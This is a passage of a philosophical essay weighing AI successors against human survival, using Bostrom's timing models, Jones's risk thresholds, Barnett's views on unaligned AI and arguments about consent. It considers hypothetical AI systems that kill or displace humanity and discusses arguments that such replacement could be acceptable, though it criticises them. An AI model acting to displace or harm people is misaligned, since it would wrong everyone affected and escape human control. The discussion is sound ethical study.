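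People would also disagree about which human traits to preserve, such as whether the heirs should be religious, competitive or able to grieve. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting an algorithm choose, since in an emergency there may be no time for a democratic decision that everyone accepts. They hope that machine learning could consider all the relevant data without bias. But data about what people are like, or even what they want, doesn't settle which traits deserve to last. Somebody would first have to specify what the algorithm should count as a good choice, and people would disagree about that too. It might be wiser to make many different heirs, who could argue with each other, than to choose a single set of traits.

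### How the successors come to power

How good a world run by AI successors would be is a separate question from whether someone acted wrongly in bringing it about. Two histories could end with the same flourishing artificial civilisation. In one, people freely have fewer children over several centuries and leave their affairs to the machines. In the other, the machines kill everyone. A totalist may find the later centuries equally good in both, but the second history still includes the murder of billions of people. Anyone who would refuse to kill an innocent person for the sake of Shakespeare's plays should also refuse to excuse those murders on the grounds that the machines later did excellent science.

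Lavazza and Vilaça consider the possibility that a superintelligent system destroys humanity but is also a kind of "super-successor" to it, because people made and taught the system. They compare the system to Cain, who killed his brother and had both good and bad descendants. The comparison supports a distinction between the wrong of the killing and the worth of those who come after it, because nobody blames Cain's innocent descendants for the murder or thinks their good deeds made it right.

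People can be wronged without being killed. Sutton expects resources to move to the most intelligent beings. If rising prices for land and energy left people unable to raise children, humanity could dwindle without violence, but it would be misleading to say that people had chosen this. Shiller's proposal avoids this problem because he accepts that people may have a right to have children. But like any voluntary extinction, a replacement that respected that right would probably never be complete.

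How the successors came to power may also affect whether they count as continuing humanity's work. A rival who murdered Halley for his notes could have measured the distance to the Sun, but few people would say he was carrying on Halley's work.

### Four successors and six views

The table compares each kind of successor with a future of the same length in which humans flourish, and shows what would be lost. It doesn't cover how the successors came to power. The uploads in it are conscious and live well.

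| What matters | Uploads | Conscious, flourishing AI | Conscious AI with alien aims | Productive AI without consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional good lives | Nothing | Nothing | Disputed | Everything |
| Humanity's final value | Disputed | Disputed | Nearly everything | Everything |
| Knowledge | Little | Little | Little, if they are curious | Disputed |
| Art | Little | Disputed | Nearly everything | Everything |
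| Ordinary life | Disputed | Disputed | Nearly everything | Everything |
| What humans could become | Nothing | Disputed | Nearly everything | Everything |

On the additional-lives view, conscious AI with alien aims is a hard case because philosophers disagree about what makes a life good. Suppose a trillion minds spend their lives sorting pebbles into heaps and enjoy every minute. Their lives are wonderful if pleasure is all that matters, but may be barely worth living if a good life also requires worthwhile activities. The entry for unconscious AI is more certain, although Greaves's exception applies, since such a system might create other beings whose lives went well.

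The human abilities Frick lists could survive in both uploads and flourishing AI, so someone who values humanity for those abilities might regret little if either replaced us. A follower of Cohen would regret much more, because they see humanity as a particular valuable thing and its successors as something else. Uploads have a better claim than AI to continue humanity, because they would remember being human and would have known the people who came before them.

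The last entry for knowledge depends on what understanding is. An unconscious system might understand theorems in one sense, since it might prove them, explain them and use them to prove others. But if understanding matters only as part of what makes someone's life good, the system's science would have no value in itself once nobody was left to read it. Conscious AI could value discovery as we do, and could even finish human projects if it continued them as humanity's own.

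Art could pass from humans to flourishing AI as traditions already pass between peoples. A machine that learned ballads from human singers, loved them and changed the verses would be doing what singers have always done. Even AI successors that never age might find meaning in songs about growing old, just as people enjoy epics about wars they never fought.

How much of ordinary life would continue depends on how closely the successors' lives resemble ours. Uploads with virtual bodies could still marry, cook and tease their friends, but it is unclear what would happen to a marriage if one partner made many copies of himself. Flourishing AI might have friendships as deep as any between humans, but no childhoods or families. People who value friendship wherever it occurs would welcome those friendships, but they would be little consolation to people who want human families to continue.

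Transhumanists could also disagree about whether anything would be lost if flourishing AI systems replaced humanity. Bostrom's broad definition of humanity would include such systems, and their lives might be as good as those he hopes posthumans will have. But he also argues that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive, and they would miss that benefit if AI systems took their place.

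## How much may living people be asked to risk or give up for humanity's future?

If transformative AI could stop people ageing, everyone who dies before it arrives will miss the chance of a much longer life. But if it could also end humanity, hurrying might kill everyone and prevent all later generations from existing. Suppose researchers could make it safer by taking another ten years. Whether people should wait depends both on facts about AI and medicine and on why humanity's survival matters.

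### Gambling with one's own life

A hypothetical woman has 40 years left to live, but would have 1,000 if AI succeeded and would die at once if it failed. If the chance of failure is *x*, her life expectancy with AI is (1 − *x*) × 1,000 years. If she cares only about her life expectancy, she should accept AI whenever this is more than 40 years, which means accepting any risk of death below 96 per cent.

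Hardly anyone would take that bet, and its assumptions are all open to doubt. AI might add decades instead of centuries. If success would give her only 60 years in total, she should accept a risk of at most a third. She may value the next 40 years more than any later 40, since most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them today. She may also care about her children, or about humanity. The calculation also assumes that she must choose now or never, but she might do better to wait for a safer version.

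Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a similar calculation using 1,400 years, roughly the average lifespan if people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and gets a threshold of 97 per cent. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He thinks Russian roulette is a bad comparison because people aren't safe without superintelligence either, since about 170,000 die every day.

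Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves. In his model, someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by roughly 2.5 percentage points, or slightly less, because someone who dies waiting loses only a chance of the long life. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year lowers it by 2 points, and the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the first year lowers it by 5 points, and the best delay is over nine years.

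Some results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depend heavily on personal preferences. If launching superintelligence carries a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe that never falls, someone who values every year of life equally should launch it at once. Someone who discounts future years by 3 per cent annually should launch it at once if life afterwards would be twice as good, and otherwise never.

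Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to test. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then, if necessary, pausing for a few months or years before deploying the system widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

All these models count only the interests of people who already exist, and Bostrom says they don't by themselves support any policy. A reader on the forum LessWrong feared that people would quote *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as general support for speed. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people's interests, but that this standpoint might be part of a more plausible view.

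### Counting later generations

About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would mean 600 million deaths. Suppose it also lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That would save 80 million of the roughly 8 billion people now alive in expectation, far fewer than 600 million. But on Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, it would also save 5 trillion future lives in expectation, more than 8,000 times the number of deaths.

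The table shows by how many percentage points a ten-year delay must reduce the risk to be worth 600 million deaths. The last column is based on years of life instead of lives, assuming that AI would give everyone now alive another 1,000 years and that future lives would last 100 years.

| Who counts | Reduction needed, counting lives | Reduction needed, counting years |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
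| Also 500 billion future people | 0.12 points | About 1 point |
| Also 500 trillion future people | 0.00012 points | 0.0012 points |

In the middle row, humanity continues to face a 1 per cent risk of extinction every century. A totalist who expects that future and measures value in years should find a one-percentage-point reduction in risk barely worth a ten-year wait. If they accept Sagan's estimate instead, they should be willing to wait ten years for a reduction about a thousand times smaller.

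All three rows assume that AI would have prevented all 600 million deaths, which would require the treatments to work immediately and reach everyone. They also assume that nothing else becomes more dangerous during the delay. Binder, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), weighs the risk from AI against the other risks humanity faces while it waits, and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole. The last two rows also assume that future lives would be good, that it matters whether possible people exist, and that no AI successors with valuable lives would take humanity's place.

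Someone who isn't moved by the number of future people may still want to wait. Frick's argument gives a strong reason to prevent extinction, and humanity would keep its final value through a ten-year delay. Unfinished research and living traditions would also survive the delay. But none of these views quantifies the value of survival, so we can't use them to work out how many deaths a given reduction in risk is worth. The 600 million also include people's parents and friends, which matters to someone who values ordinary life. Transhumanists face a similar conflict, because ten years is far too short to count as permanent stagnation, but people who die in those years will never become posthuman.

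### Wealth, longer lives and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a one-off risk of extinction society should accept in return for AI's potential benefits. He assumes that without AI, consumption per person grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, either growth rises to 10 per cent or consumption immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate may halve.

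The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called *γ* (gamma). When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount, without limit. When *γ* is 2 or 3, the improvements shrink quickly and there is a ceiling that no amount of wealth can raise. These are Jones's highest acceptable risks:

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
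|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who already live comfortably would gain little from more wealth and could lose their lives. The prospect of longer lives justifies a much larger risk. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and Jones points out that this benefit is "in the same units" as the risk, since both concern how long people live.

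Giving more weight to the future makes society more cautious if AI raises consumption but doesn't lengthen lives. With *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. This seems to contradict the argument for waiting, but in Jones's model society must choose between AI now and never. If society can have the same benefits ten years later, only the people who die in the meantime miss out on them. Jones notes that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered.

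Jones also admits that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying. Anyone who agrees with Parfit about the two wars should use lower cut-offs than Jones's.

### Does impartial concern for welfare favour delay?

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, denies that extinction caused by AI would mean the loss of trillions of valuable lives. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he considers three moral perspectives and thinks only one clearly favours a long delay. He finds that perspective uncompelling.

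Barnett argues that AI systems able to replace humanity would probably have complex preferences and might be conscious, so they could build a valuable civilisation. An impartial utilitarian, he reasons, has no reason to mind that its members aren't human. He also holds that nobody has good evidence that it would be worth less than a human civilisation, so the distant future gives no clear reason either to hurry or to wait. The decision then depends on the interests of people now alive, who would gain from faster medical progress if the risk were fairly low. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a special preference for the human species.

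He considers extinction unacceptable and a terrible disaster for everyone who died. He also allows that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay if AI systems would lack consciousness or cause immense suffering.

Some critics reply that we can be much more confident that humans matter morally than that AI systems do. Others doubt that AI systems would care about the right things. One reply to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that the kinds of beings who exist may matter much more than how many there are, and that humans who reflect on their values may well come to agree. Barnett answers that AI systems will learn from human data, and that each human generation is replaced by one with somewhat different values anyway.

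With numbers as large as Sagan's, a tiny difference in value between a human civilisation and an AI one would determine whether a totalist should want to lower the risk of human extinction. If the AI civilisation were worth 1 per cent less, lowering the risk by one percentage point would still be worth 50 billion lives. If it were worth 1 per cent more, a totalist should welcome the risk. Nobody can compare them that precisely, so Barnett is right that impartial concern for welfare doesn't automatically favour human survival. But that uncertainty is a reason to wait, as it was for Shiller's proposal, and people could use the time to find ways of giving AI systems better values.

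Barnett is probably also right that many supporters of delay care about humanity in particular, but this is an objection only to those who claim to be impartial utilitarians. Frick, Cohen and Scheffler openly give other reasons for wanting humanity to survive.

Even the wishes of living people may not favour developing AI quickly. One critic told Barnett that most people badly want humanity to continue, citing the despair in *The Children of Men*. Barnett answered that if people cared so much about posterity, they would save far more of their income for it. But private savings do almost nothing to prevent extinction, so people's reluctance to save is poor evidence of what they would give up to prevent it.

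### Who may take the risk?

Finneron-Burns notes that what is good for humanity can conflict with what is good for individual humans. If climate change threatens humanity's survival, people could lower the risk by giving up meat, travel and washing machines, perhaps to the point of real suffering. She isn't sure whether humanity's value could outweigh that suffering. Some people might have to give up even more if AI were delayed, since those who were old or ill could lose their only chance of a cure.

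Patients are not entitled to a cure whatever the harm to others, though a cancer patient might say that anyone who blocks a cure is killing her. If a factory making a vital drug had a one in twenty chance of poisoning a whole city, the city would be justified in closing it. But the city would owe the patients good evidence of the danger and a serious effort to find them another treatment.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but someone who objects to superintelligence can't avoid the risk once others build it. People's interests also differ. A healthy 20-year-old woman has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, so if the benefits were delayed by ten years, she would have less than a 1 per cent chance of dying before they arrived. A woman of 90 would probably die during the wait. If waiting would lower the risk from AI from 10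 per cent to 5, the younger woman has good reason to want the delay, but the older one doesn't.

Bostrom accepts that such conflicts exist. He argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours speed, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. His argument assumes that the benefits would reach these people, and it does not replace asking them.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, complains that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström will live to 65. Binder adds a reason to worry about leaving the decision to developers. Developers who care only about their own survival have reason to accept larger risks than would be good for humanity. Better safety techniques might therefore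 just encourage them to go ahead sooner.

Consent can't require everyone's agreement, because neither going ahead nor waiting would ever get it. Aeroplanes fly over people who never consented to the danger, but that danger is tiny, courts can compensate the victims' families, and governments can ground the planes. After extinction there would be nobody left to compensate or to change the policy. It therefore seems wrong for a company to decide alone to impose a serious risk of extinction, even if it sincerely believes the gamble is in everyone's interest. At the least, institutions answerable to the people at risk should decide.

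Even unanimous consent might not be enough to justify risking extinction. Suppose everyone now alive agreed to a 90 per cent risk of extinction in return for a chance of very long lives. On the equivalence view, it is hard to find anything wrong with this. But if humanity has final value, or if it matters that later people exist, the present generation would be risking more than its own lives.

### Swamped by possible people

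On Sagan's estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 500 million expected lives. A totalist must then rank that reduction above saving 400 million people from certain death. If humanity settled a hundred billion solar systems, with 500 trillion people in each, lowering the risk by even one in a trillion would outweigh the lives of everyone now alive. The needs of living people would then count for little, except to the extent that meeting them helped future generations.

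A totalist can reply that large numbers ought to matter, as they do when we save a million people instead of one. She can add that governments that abuse living people seldom make the future better. That is probably true, but it protects living people only when harming them would also be bad for the future. We can protect them more firmly by denying that people must always bring about the best outcome. Someone can believe that humanity's survival is enormously valuable and still think that some ways of securing it are forbidden and that nobody is required to make certain sacrifices for it.

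Tiny probabilities are also suspect because nobody can estimate them. A policy that seems to lower the risk by one in a million might easily raise it. Bostrom lists ways even a well-meant pause could backfire. It might drive research into secret military projects, let computing power build up so that later progress is dangerously sudden, or become permanent. These doubts matter less when there is good evidence that a delay would lower the risk by several percentage points.

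Some large sacrifices can be justified without counting the interests of people who might exist in the future. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the fact that American officials value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head. After allowing for the chance that the money achieves little, he finds that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he considers. The main exceptions combine a low risk with ineffective spending. For the United States, 1 per cent is more than $310 billion a year. Jones says the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (quoted in Stanford GSB, 2026).

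Spending on ordinary medicine could also reduce the risk that living people die while waiting for safer AI. Bostrom imagines that doctors learn, without superintelligence, to slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then expose living people to less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. A society that asks its old and sick to wait therefore has a strong reason to fund research on ageing as well as on AI safety.
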